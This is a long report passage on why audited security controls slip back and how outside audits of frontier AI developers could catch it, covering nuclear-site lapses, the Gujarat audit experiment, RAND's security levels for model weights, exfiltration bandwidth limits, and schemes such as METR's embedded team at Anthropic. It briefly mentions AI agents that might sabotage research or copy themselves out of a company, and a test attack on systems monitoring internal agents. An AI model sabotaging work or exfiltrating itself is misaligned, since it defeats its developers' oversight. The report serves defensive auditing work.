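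The inspector general's 2004 recommendations at Y-12 were also easy to close without solving the problem. The inspector general asked officials to evaluate or consider the investigation's findings and take appropriate action, but set no deadlines and described no test that would show whether the leaks had stopped. One recommendation concerned whether the same contractor should both plan exercises and take part in them. NNSA agreed with the recommendations and listed corrective actions, but by 2012 contractors were again handling a test of their own people in advance. This was a written test rather than a mock attack, so it is close to a repeat finding, though it may not strictly count as one.

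In 2012 the federal official who received the test did not think commenting on it was his job, so nobody on the government's side was clearly in charge. A stronger recommendation would have made one named federal official responsible for test materials from a fixed date. It could also have required outsiders to check a year later who had seen the next test in advance.

The person who retests a repair should have nothing to gain from passing it. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat were not eligible to audit those factories, so they had no clients there to please.

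Overseers also need to penalize repeat findings, though the penalties can be smaller if auditors retest more of the findings that were closed. Suppose a proper repair costs $100,000, and a superficial one that lasts just long enough to close the finding costs $20,000. If auditors later retest a quarter of closed findings, the penalty for a repeat must exceed $320,000 before the proper repair is cheaper on average. If they retest every closed finding, a penalty just over $80,000 is enough.

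A regulator can impose that cost by taking a deposit. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator required about 3 per cent of the factories to post a bank guarantee against their future environmental performance. A security regulator could similarly hold money and return it only if a repair still worked after two years. This would reward upkeep more directly than a fine for the original failure. However, the experiment did not vary the penalties, so it can't show whether deposits work better than fines.

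### Fines, fees, licences, publicity and boards

The evidence that fines work is weak. The $3.3 million fine at Los Alamos came shortly before reports of another serious incident, although one case can't show that the fine had no effect. A single fine also gives managers little reason to maintain a repair unless they expect another.

Fees can do better because they recur, but the incentives at Los Alamos mostly rewarded speed and compliance. A fee that depends on test scores also gives a contractor a reason to cheat. In 2004, the inspector general made a more sensible suggestion for Y-12, that officials consider the compromised exercises when setting the guard contractor's fee. The contractor could then lose money for tainting a test even if its guards had won the exercise.

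The best evidence here is for taking away the right to operate. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10 per cent of the factories in the year before the experiment, so factories had reason to take its threats seriously. The dirtiest ones polluted less when the audits became more honest. But the threat of a shutdown only works when the overseer can manage without the organisation it would shut down. OPM kept systems running without valid authorisation because it needed them every day. A government that depends on one cloud provider, or on one laboratory's weapons work, has a similar problem.

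Publishing a warning seems to work poorly when the product passes anyway. FedRAMP told agencies in its notice to be careful with GCC High, but the authorisation still helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions of dollars, according to the extract in Schneier. Overseers also can't publish every security finding in detail without helping attackers, but they could safely publish the numbers of overdue and repeat findings.

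Reporting audit findings to the board has a plausible advantage, because directors can fund a repair and overrule a manager who wants to postpone it. As Desai notes, the White House accord calls for an independent board committee to oversee findings and the company's response. The accord is too recent to show whether such committees get repairs made, and directors may share the managers' wish to release a product on time.

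### Do harsh penalties make people hide problems?

If managers punish every broken control severely, staff have a reason to hide the ones they find. Suppose hiding a fault takes $20,000 of effort and auditors find 30 per cent of hidden faults. If the penalty is the same whether staff report the fault or auditors find it, hiding it is cheaper than reporting it once the penalty exceeds about $28,600. With a $100,000 penalty, hiding the fault costs $50,000 on average, while reporting it costs $100,000.

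Overseers can fix this and keep the large penalty by charging less than $50,000 for faults that staff report themselves. They can also search harder for hidden faults. If auditors found 90 per cent of them, hiding a fault would cost $110,000 on average, so staff would do better to report it even if they faced the full penalty.

There is little direct evidence from security, but in Gujarat two groups of factories faced the same regulator and penalties under different audit systems. Many factories under the usual system escaped those penalties through false reports. False reports became much rarer under the new system, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. Severe penalties may therefore encourage concealment mainly where it is easy.

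Duflo and colleagues found no clear sign that stricter auditing drove factories to avoid audits altogether. Under the new system, 70 per cent of factories submitted an audit in each year, compared with 74 per cent in the first year and 64 per cent in the second under the usual system. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the worst polluters may not have submitted audits under either system.

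A US indictment announced in December 2025 alleges that a former senior manager at a government contractor hid a cloud platform's security deficiencies from outside assessors in 2020 and 2021. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, it also alleges that she told others to hide the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. These allegations are unproven. The charges include obstruction of a federal audit. *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*, an analysis by the law firm Foley, describes them as a step beyond the civil cases that prosecutors had brought before. Punishing people for deceiving an auditor, rather than for having a broken control, deters concealment without discouraging people from admitting faults.

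## What would an auditor check on model weights and access?

An auditor checking whether the controls on model weights have held must first find the weights, which are in several places at once at a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable models). RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists five environments that need protection. The first is training, where the weights are still changing. The second is research, where staff work on finished models, for example by fine-tuning them (training them a little further for a particular purpose). The other three cover use by the developer's own staff, by customers who reach the models over the internet through the developer's servers, and by customers who run a copy on their own machines.

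Each environment can hold many copies of the weights. Developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training and make variants for particular customers or partners. Researchers may also copy weights to another server without anyone keeping track. If a developer rents machines from a cloud company, that company's guards and technicians control the building.

An auditor would list everyone with access to the weights. Besides people who can open the file, RAND counts anyone who can change the code that reads the weights or the settings that protect them, so the list should include engineers who maintain that code. Contractors may have the same access as staff. Some vendors, such as makers of security software, have constant access, while others have it only for one job, such as setting up servers. In 2022 attackers got into Okta, a firm that manages logins, through one of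 its vendors, and then used Okta to reach 366 companies.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are a newer kind of user. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect models to write and run research experiments. They treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, though their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to it. An auditor can at least ask which accounts the agents use and what those accounts can access.

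### Five Security Levels

RAND built its scale from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and senior staff at AI companies. Each level corresponds to a class of attackers and has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures a system would probably need to stop them.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
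|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who opened them, a second login step |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, a search for stray copies, an external review |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Fewer people with access, restricted interfaces, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
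| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

An auditor can check whether a developer has the measures in place, but can't directly check whether they would stop the attackers they are meant to stop. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that made the theft a top priority. A finding that a developer "meets SL4" would therefore be easier to dispute than one about SL2, even if both audits were equally careful.

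RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a complete standard, and it warns that extra strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A points total like CMMC's would therefore be a poor measure of weight security, because a developer could earn nearly all the points and still leave one copy of the weights poorly protected.

The SL2 benchmark already calls for an accredited outside organisation to review the system and try to break into it before anyone considers it secure, but sets no date for the next review. SL3 adds ongoing break-in tests and frequent comparisons of each system's settings with an approved baseline, which are much better at catching controls that have slipped back.

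Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, a group preparing for the highest level, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She said this was not public information, and the estimate is now more than a year old. SL2 does not cover insiders, so if her estimate was right, most developers had not yet finished their protection against them.

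### What others have built on the scale

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five levels for weights, which they call WSL1 to WSL5, and added five for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5. Algorithmic insights are the techniques that make AI systems better. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but insights also spread through documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights, so an auditor who reports a level has to say which scale it is on.

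The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5, the top security level, into a standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it works with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies. Its March 2026 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

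The draft would put the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only software the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave would stay within one building and have a physical limit on how much data could leave it. At least two authorised people would have to be present in the secure area, and vendors would need an escort at all times.

These rules are specific enough to audit, but the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. It also lets the developer decide how often to review the list of software allowed to run near the weights. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the secure buildings, so that approval would not count as an external audit. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which probably makes it more practical but is also a reason for someone else to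 set the review intervals.

### Eight controls, and how they slip

The table lists eight controls and the level at which each first appears in RAND's benchmarks. The relapses, tests and measures are inferences, mostly from lapses at organisations such as Los Alamos and Equifax, rather than from measurements at AI developers. The tests use dummy files or harmless requests. Only a few people, none of whom run the control being tested, would know about a test in advance.

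| Control and purpose | How it tends to relapse | Evidence to ask for | Performance test | Measure between audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inventory of copies** (SL2): leave no copy unprotected | Researchers make copies for a project and nobody lists or deletes them | Owner, location and deletion date of every copy | Put a large dummy file in an unapproved place and see whether staff find it | Unlisted copies found, and how long each existed |
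| **Number of people with access** (SL3): leave fewer people who could steal the weights or be tricked | People change jobs and keep their old access | Every person and automated account with access, with a reason and an end date | Check that accounts of recent leavers and movers no longer work | Accounts with access each day, and the share with no current reason |
| **Approval by two people** (SL3): stop anyone acting alone | The second person approves without looking, or emergency exceptions become routine | Requests, approvals, refusals and exceptions | Submit a harmless request that breaks the rules | Share of actions that used an exception |
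| **Limits on outgoing data** (SL4): make theft slow enough to notice | Staff raise the limit for one transfer and forget to lower it | History of every change to the limit | Send dummy data above the limit and see whether the system blocks it | Hours spent above the approved limit |
| **Hardened interfaces** (SL3): let staff use a model without copying it | A new tool bypasses the approved interface | Every program that can read the weights, and its last review | Ask a researcher with ordinary access to try to copy a dummy weight file | Programs with direct access, and how many lack a review |
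| **Logging and review** (SL2): detect misuse | A new server sends no logs, or nobody reads the alerts | Logs that staff can't edit, and what reviewers did about alerts | Carry out an agreed unusual action and time the response | Share of servers sending logs, and age of unread alerts |
| **Insider-risk programme** (SL3): respond to warning signs among staff | Checks stop after hiring, or departments stop sharing concerns | Dates of checks and anonymised case records | Run a fictional case through the programme | Overdue checks, and time from warning to decision |
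| **Vendor access** (SL2): keep a supplier's weakness from becoming the developer's | An account outlives the contract | Vendor accounts matched to current contracts | Ask a former vendor to try its old login | Vendor accounts with no current contract |

Auditors should start with the developer's inventory of weight copies, because they can't test the protection of a copy that nobody has listed. Sampling from that inventory won't reveal missing copies, so auditors need a second source, such as records of how much storage each team uses. Frontier models can take up terabytes, which makes a stray copy easier to spot than a stray document.

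RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some said the number had to fall to the low tens, and others thought that was unnecessary or unworkable. An auditor can check whether controls have slipped without settling this disagreement. If a developer approved access for 50 people and 80 have it a year later, the auditor can ask whether the policy changed or 30 people have access they shouldn't.

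Two-person approval is hard to judge from records because careful and careless approvals look the same. If the second approver is only occasionally careless, a single test request will probably miss the problem, so the auditor should spread several test requests over the year. The auditor should also ask whether an AI agent can give either approval, because the second approval adds little if the same model writes a request and approves it.

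The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Supporters thought them very useful and compatible with normal work, while critics thought them ineffective and harmful to it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to stretch the time a covert theft would take from minutes or hours to days or years, as a step from SL3 to SL4. A limit of 1 megabit per second would achieve this by itself, since copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 185 days at that rate, compared with four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second.

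A brief lapse could therefore undo the whole benefit. If staff raised the limit to a gigabit per second for one weekend, there would be time to copy the weights several times over, even though the limit had held for more than 99 per cent of the year. The auditor should check the longest single period above the limit as well as the yearly total. Thiergart and colleagues would send large transfers on encrypted physical media instead. That makes the limit harder to relax, but they accept that it might rule out training one model across distant data centres. Managers who want to train that way would have a strong reason to seek an exception.

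A hardened interface lets researchers send a model questions or run approved experiments without giving them the file that contains its weights. RAND thinks most uses of the weights don't need flexible access to the whole file. Some AI chips can prove cryptographically which software they are running. An automated check of that proof could reveal an unapproved program the same day, although the protections on current commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

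Announcing an audit in advance does little harm where these measures come from records that staff can't edit, but checking the insider-risk programme takes more care. A developer that reports no cases may have trustworthy staff, or its managers may have stopped passing on concerns. Submitting a fictional case helps auditors tell which is true, as long as the people handling it don't know it is fictional.

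### How much confidence an audit can give

A Security Level describes how well a developer protects its weights, while the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how much confidence an audit provides in its conclusion. A thorough audit may find that security is poor, so a developer can have a low Security Level even when the audit's Assurance Level is high.

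| Level | Length of audit | What auditors can examine | Deception they could still miss | When feasible, and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system through an interface, some internal information and written statements | Any intentional concealment | Already feasible in January 2026; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Samples of logs, security documents, past incidents and decisions, plus staff interviews | Long-running concealment and undisclosed systems | Early to mid-2026, with investment; $1 million or more |
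| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model, and any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections, by several independently chosen teams | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

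The costs are very uncertain, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They want pilots of AAL-3 and later AAL-4, and think governments may eventually need AAL-4 to verify international agreements.

An AAL-1 audit would reveal little about whether weight security had slipped. Auditors at that level mostly test the model itself and largely accept the company's statements without verifying them, so they couldn't do most of the checks on the eight controls. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can protect its public product well but leave its weight storage comparatively exposed, which an auditor who examined only the product would miss.

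AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors are expected to catch basic failures of security controls and gaps between policy and practice. These auditors still work from samples, so they could miss a lapse on a server they didn't check, and they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Continuous monitoring is limited at AAL-2 and becomes extensive only at AAL-3, so an AAL-2 auditor would rely heavily on the developer's own records of what happened between visits.

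Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for an AAL-3 audit. Developers could adopt central payment and back-checks, like those used in Gujarat, for AAL-2 audits without waiting for the technology that the higher levels need.

### When a clean result should expire

Brundage and colleagues want audit results to remain valid only while the facts they rest on remain true. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on. A change that breaks one of those conditions would trigger a warning or an automatic downgrade until someone has reviewed the change. A simpler version gives the certificate an expiry date.

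A certificate might depend on no more than 60 accounts having access to the model weights and no copies existing outside four named buildings. If the developer gave a 61st account access in March, the certificate would change in March rather than at the next yearly audit. Managers would then face a consequence while the control was slipping, which can't happen with a periodic audit.

The method depends on somebody reporting the change. If the developer counts the accounts itself, staff may put off recording the 61st account. The conditions should also cover only significant changes, because readers will soon ignore a certificate that changes every week for trivial reasons. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review of an AI developer.

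Different parts of a developer would also have different audit cycles. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep reviews once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after events such as a new release or an incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings that change daily. They count a company's overall security as slow to change. That is reasonable for the design of a data centre, but not for the list of people who can access the weights, which may change every day. At Livermore, even a guard force went from good to failing within 16 months.

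### Are AI developers harder to audit than a nuclear site?

An AI developer may have a new model, new servers and new research tools within weeks of an inspection, whereas a plutonium vault changes little between inspections. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, acknowledges that some reviews capture a single point in time and may miss later degradation.

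But some things near the weights can change more slowly. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers can try out new code freely outside the enclaves, while code inside them needs testing and a signature. Auditors could then concentrate on a small area where every change leaves a record. This helps less with models that serve the public, because they have to stay connected to customers. RAND said in 2024 that developers needed more research before they could serve customers at SL5.

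Fast hiring makes relapse more likely because access lists grow and a smaller share of staff remember the incident that led to a rule. If a developer doubles its staff in a year, at least half of them will have joined since the last yearly audit. Giving every permission an end date helps, because access then lapses unless someone renews it. Auditors can also test more of the newest accounts. Background checks are harder to speed up, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough for SL5 without government help.

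Researchers' need for access is a harder problem, because much of an AI developer's work is studying and improving models, whereas few people at a nuclear site have to handle the plutonium. Hardened interfaces meet part of that need, but only if researchers are willing to use them. An auditor should therefore measure both how many researchers have approval and how long they wait for it. A long wait is an early sign that people may start borrowing accounts, as staff did at the company Kirlappos and colleagues studied.

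The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Its report mainly covers tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, and excludes broader auditing. The shortage should be less severe for weights and access, because checking accounts against a list of current staff is ordinary security work. Brundage and colleagues note that plenty of firms already test computer security, and suggest that a lead auditor bring them together with AI specialists. They also propose accrediting auditors and training academic researchers to join audits.

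Those proposals would help less at SL4 and SL5, where testers need experience of how intelligence agencies work. The small number of developers also makes independence harder to protect. Rules in other fields often consider an audit firm's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers and charged them equally would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. It could reduce that share by auditing other kinds of company.

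Auditors are a security risk, because someone who has tested every control knows which ones are weak. Nuclear inspectors usually hold government clearances, which most private AI auditors do not. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to prove they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and then to receive only what they need. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the company.

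These precautions make sense, but a developer could also use them to steer an audit. If the developer decides the minimum an auditor needs to see, it can withhold records that would show a lapse, and an escort can see which control the auditor is about to test. The auditor should choose the sample, and someone independent should settle disputes about access. Auditors seldom need the weights themselves, since they can test most of the eight controls with dummy files, lists and logs. Any accounts they receive should appear on the developer's access list with an end date, so that the audit doesn't leave behind unused access, which is one of the problems auditors look for.

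## Which outside audits of security do frontier AI developers face?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union in December 2026 appears to require frontier AI developers to have outsiders test their controls on model weights at regular intervals. The outside scrutiny they do face comes from AI safety laws, commercial security certificates and voluntary promises. Those promises include a White House accord and an arrangement that gives six outside evaluators office space at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

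The table compares the main schemes operating in December 2026, including whether they cover the weights and whether anyone retests old findings.

| Scheme | Is it binding? | Does it cover weight security? | How often? | Who chooses the auditor? | What becomes public? | Does anyone retest old findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is, the code is voluntary | Yes | No fixed interval for outside audits | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Summaries of the developer's documents, where needed | No set duty |
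| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers must describe their protection, but need no audit | Developers review their own framework yearly | No auditor required | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | No set duty |
| ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | No, though customers may insist | Only if the developer puts the weights in scope | Usually yearly | The developer | Usually only that the company holds them | ISO auditors do, but SOC 2 readers may have to compare reports |
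| White House accord | No | Not explicitly | Not specified | In practice, the developer | Not specified | No outside retest specified |
| External review of Anthropic's risk reports | Only under company policy | It can, because the reports describe security | Reports every 3–6 months, with review compulsory only in some cases | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | The reviewer's report, without confidential details | No set duty |
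| Review of Anthropic's procedures | Only under company policy | Not directly | About yearly | Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified |
| METR's team at Anthropic | By agreement | Not expressly excluded, but apparently not a main aim | Continuous | Anthropic | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | METR could, but has no stated duty |

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on securing model weights. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

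Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers, including insiders, their controls should stop. The chapter's measures include a register of all places where unreleased weights are stored. The chapter treats outside security review as one of several sources of assurance and does not require it every year.

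Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way.

Requesting documents is a weak way to check whether security controls have slipped back, as Los Alamos showed. Independent experts could do better, but the Act describes their work as evaluating a model, so it's unclear how far they could test who can enter a server room.

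Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which gives managers some reason to maintain the controls they described.

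But SB 53 doesn't require a security audit, so the state may not learn that a control has lapsed. Developers must report certain critical incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further and provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could record a repeat finding in 2029 at the earliest, and only if they tested the same controls in both audits.

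One California proposal, SB 813, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, as first drafted. Another, AB 1405, dealt with a public register of AI auditors. A register could make it easier to find a qualified auditor and to complain about a bad one, but qualifications alone did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

### Ordinary security certificates

Before the recent schemes, outside security audits of AI developers were mostly ordinary commercial audits. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported no known cases of developers using other kinds of audits to prevent extreme risks.

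Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise SOC 2 Type 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Google has both for its cloud business. An ISO 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in the years between full ones. At each audit, the auditors review what the company did about the problems they recorded last time, which is more follow-up than the newer AI schemes explicitly require.

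The weakness of these certificates is that the company decides which products and systems they cover. Customers mostly want to know whether their own data is safe, so auditors could thoroughly examine the service that handles that data without examining the research cluster where staff keep unreleased weights. Outsiders can therefore learn little about weight security from a certificate unless they also see the statement of scope and, preferably, the list of controls the auditors tested.

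Developers also hire outside testers to try to break into their systems. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of its security plans, some of which it had already carried out (Anthropic, 2026). The plans included working with outside penetration testers to simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. Anthropic also planned to grant only temporary access to model weights, to require a written justification and another employee's approval for that access, and to plant fake weights to catch intruders.

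Tests in which attackers try to reach fake weights could provide much better evidence than a certificate. But the plans set no dates for these tests and included no commitment to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether a weakness found one year has returned the next.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as follows:

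1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

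The second and fourth layers make specific people responsible for repairs, which many audits fail to do. But the external auditor checks the controls in the first layer, and nearly everything in that layer concerns what a model can do or might do. A developer could reasonably argue that protecting the weights is part of managing cyber risk, but it could also leave weight security out of the audit and still say it had honoured the accord.

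The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It does not specify how auditors should conduct their reviews, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

### External review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's security measures and its safeguards on how people use its models and how the models behave, and discusses how well these measures and safeguards work.

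One clause addresses relapse by requiring Anthropic to keep its practice in line with the measures a report describes, or to track and report noteworthy changes and deviations, even temporary ones. For example, if staff raised a limit on outgoing data for a weekend, Anthropic might have to disclose it in the next report. But Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, and it can report only the lapses it has noticed.

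Outside reviewers could help with both problems, but the policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or if it comes amid a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of progress. Neither condition concerns the security of the weights, so the two conditions would not trigger a review if that security collapsed while Anthropic's models were below the threshold.

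The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee Anthropic, can also ask for a review. Since April 2026, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and the people they report to may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This is much looser than the limits on fees from a single client that are common in other fields.

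In a full review, at least one outside reviewer sees each section of the report, including the part on security, with almost nothing redacted. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. They do not have to test the controls, so a reviewer could find a report well argued without knowing that one of the controls it describes had since stopped working.

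Reviews also take time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*. The report was more than two months old by the second date. A list of people with access to the model weights could be out of date after that long, though the delay matters little for an argument about what a model can do.

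In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February report, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and promised a further review if any changes materially affected its opinion. Security findings need this kind of follow-up too, although the flaw here was in an argument.

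Reviewers also have to trust much of what developers tell them. For its first review of this kind, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. METR said it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its methods "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which its policy limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time without checking who could access the model weights. An internal review in 2024 produced similar procedural findings, such as that Anthropic had finished a round of model evaluations three days late.

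The standard can also change between reviews, because Anthropic writes it. The company issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. In May 2025, it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models, was meant to stop. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers did not depend on theft. That may be a fair judgement about risk, but an auditor who used only the latest version could miss that protection against insiders had weakened.

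### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built.

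Infobae reports that employees may share information with these six METR staff members as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Enforceable agreements bar the rest of METR's staff from access to the work.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator, and METR's team is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some details. METR's publication rights are similar to the middle tier's. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

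### Does METR check the security of the weights?

Protecting model weights from theft doesn't appear to be a main part of METR's task. METR's access is modeled on that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff, not its security staff. Its two published reviews of the August report cover misaligned models and the automation of AI research, and its list of work up to late November includes no review of Anthropic's weight security.

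In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This is METR's closest published work to a security audit. Agents can be insider threats too, so the exercise tested the performance of controls that could matter for protecting model weights. But it was a single exercise on a subset of the systems. Repeating it on the same systems would show whether the repairs had lasted.

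Anthropic's other named evaluators don't fill the gap. SecureBio, a non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Faculty, the AI business of consulting firm Accenture, is to evaluate models, attack them in tests and assess whether they behave as intended.

METR's team could already ask for the access list or the inventory of copies, since weight security isn't on the list of forbidden topics. Reading them would not take specialist skills, but testing whether a foreign intelligence service could get past the controls would, and METR is known mainly for its research on what models can do. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models, and in a separate incident attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time. Still, Anthropic has good reason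 to want safeguards around six outsiders with employee-like access.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks to find risks before they harm the public. Unlike with periodic audits, staff can't tidy up just before an evaluator arrives, because the evaluator is always there. An evaluator who works alongside employees may also hear in conversation that a team has stopped using an approved tool, months before this appears in a report.

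The main differences are in power and numbers. A bank can't normally refuse its examiners, and its regulator can order it to make changes. Anthropic chose METR, which applies pressure mainly by publishing what it finds.

In comments collected by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners and decades of experience with the process. METR's team would receive as much material as any employee and might spend most of its time keeping up with it. Krell wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was more positive and hoped that other developers would adopt the arrangement. Both men work in an industry that could benefit from more outside testing.

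Krell is probably right about the company as a whole, but six people could do a lot if they had a narrower job. If each works 45 weeks a year, the team has 270 person-weeks. If two people need a week to test each of the eight weight and access controls described earlier, testing every control once a quarter takes 64 person-weeks a year, or about a quarter of the team's time. Six evaluators could therefore cover the basic upkeep of weight security, but they would have to give up a lot of their work on the models.

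Rotation matters because evaluators can come to accept a problem as normal, as NASA's engineers did. The six are cut off from METR's other staff, so they can't easily ask a colleague who isn't used to the place whether something looks wrong. Replacing one or two of them each year would help, and would cost less than doubling the team.

### Who controls what evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve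 reports from new ones. By 8 October its talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed, and a week later it announced METR's terms.

Both companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal would have the developer's employees observe the evaluators. In a security audit, this would have the same drawback as an escort, and staff might also speak less freely. A second proposal would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is easier to justify, but it would make qualified auditors even scarcer.

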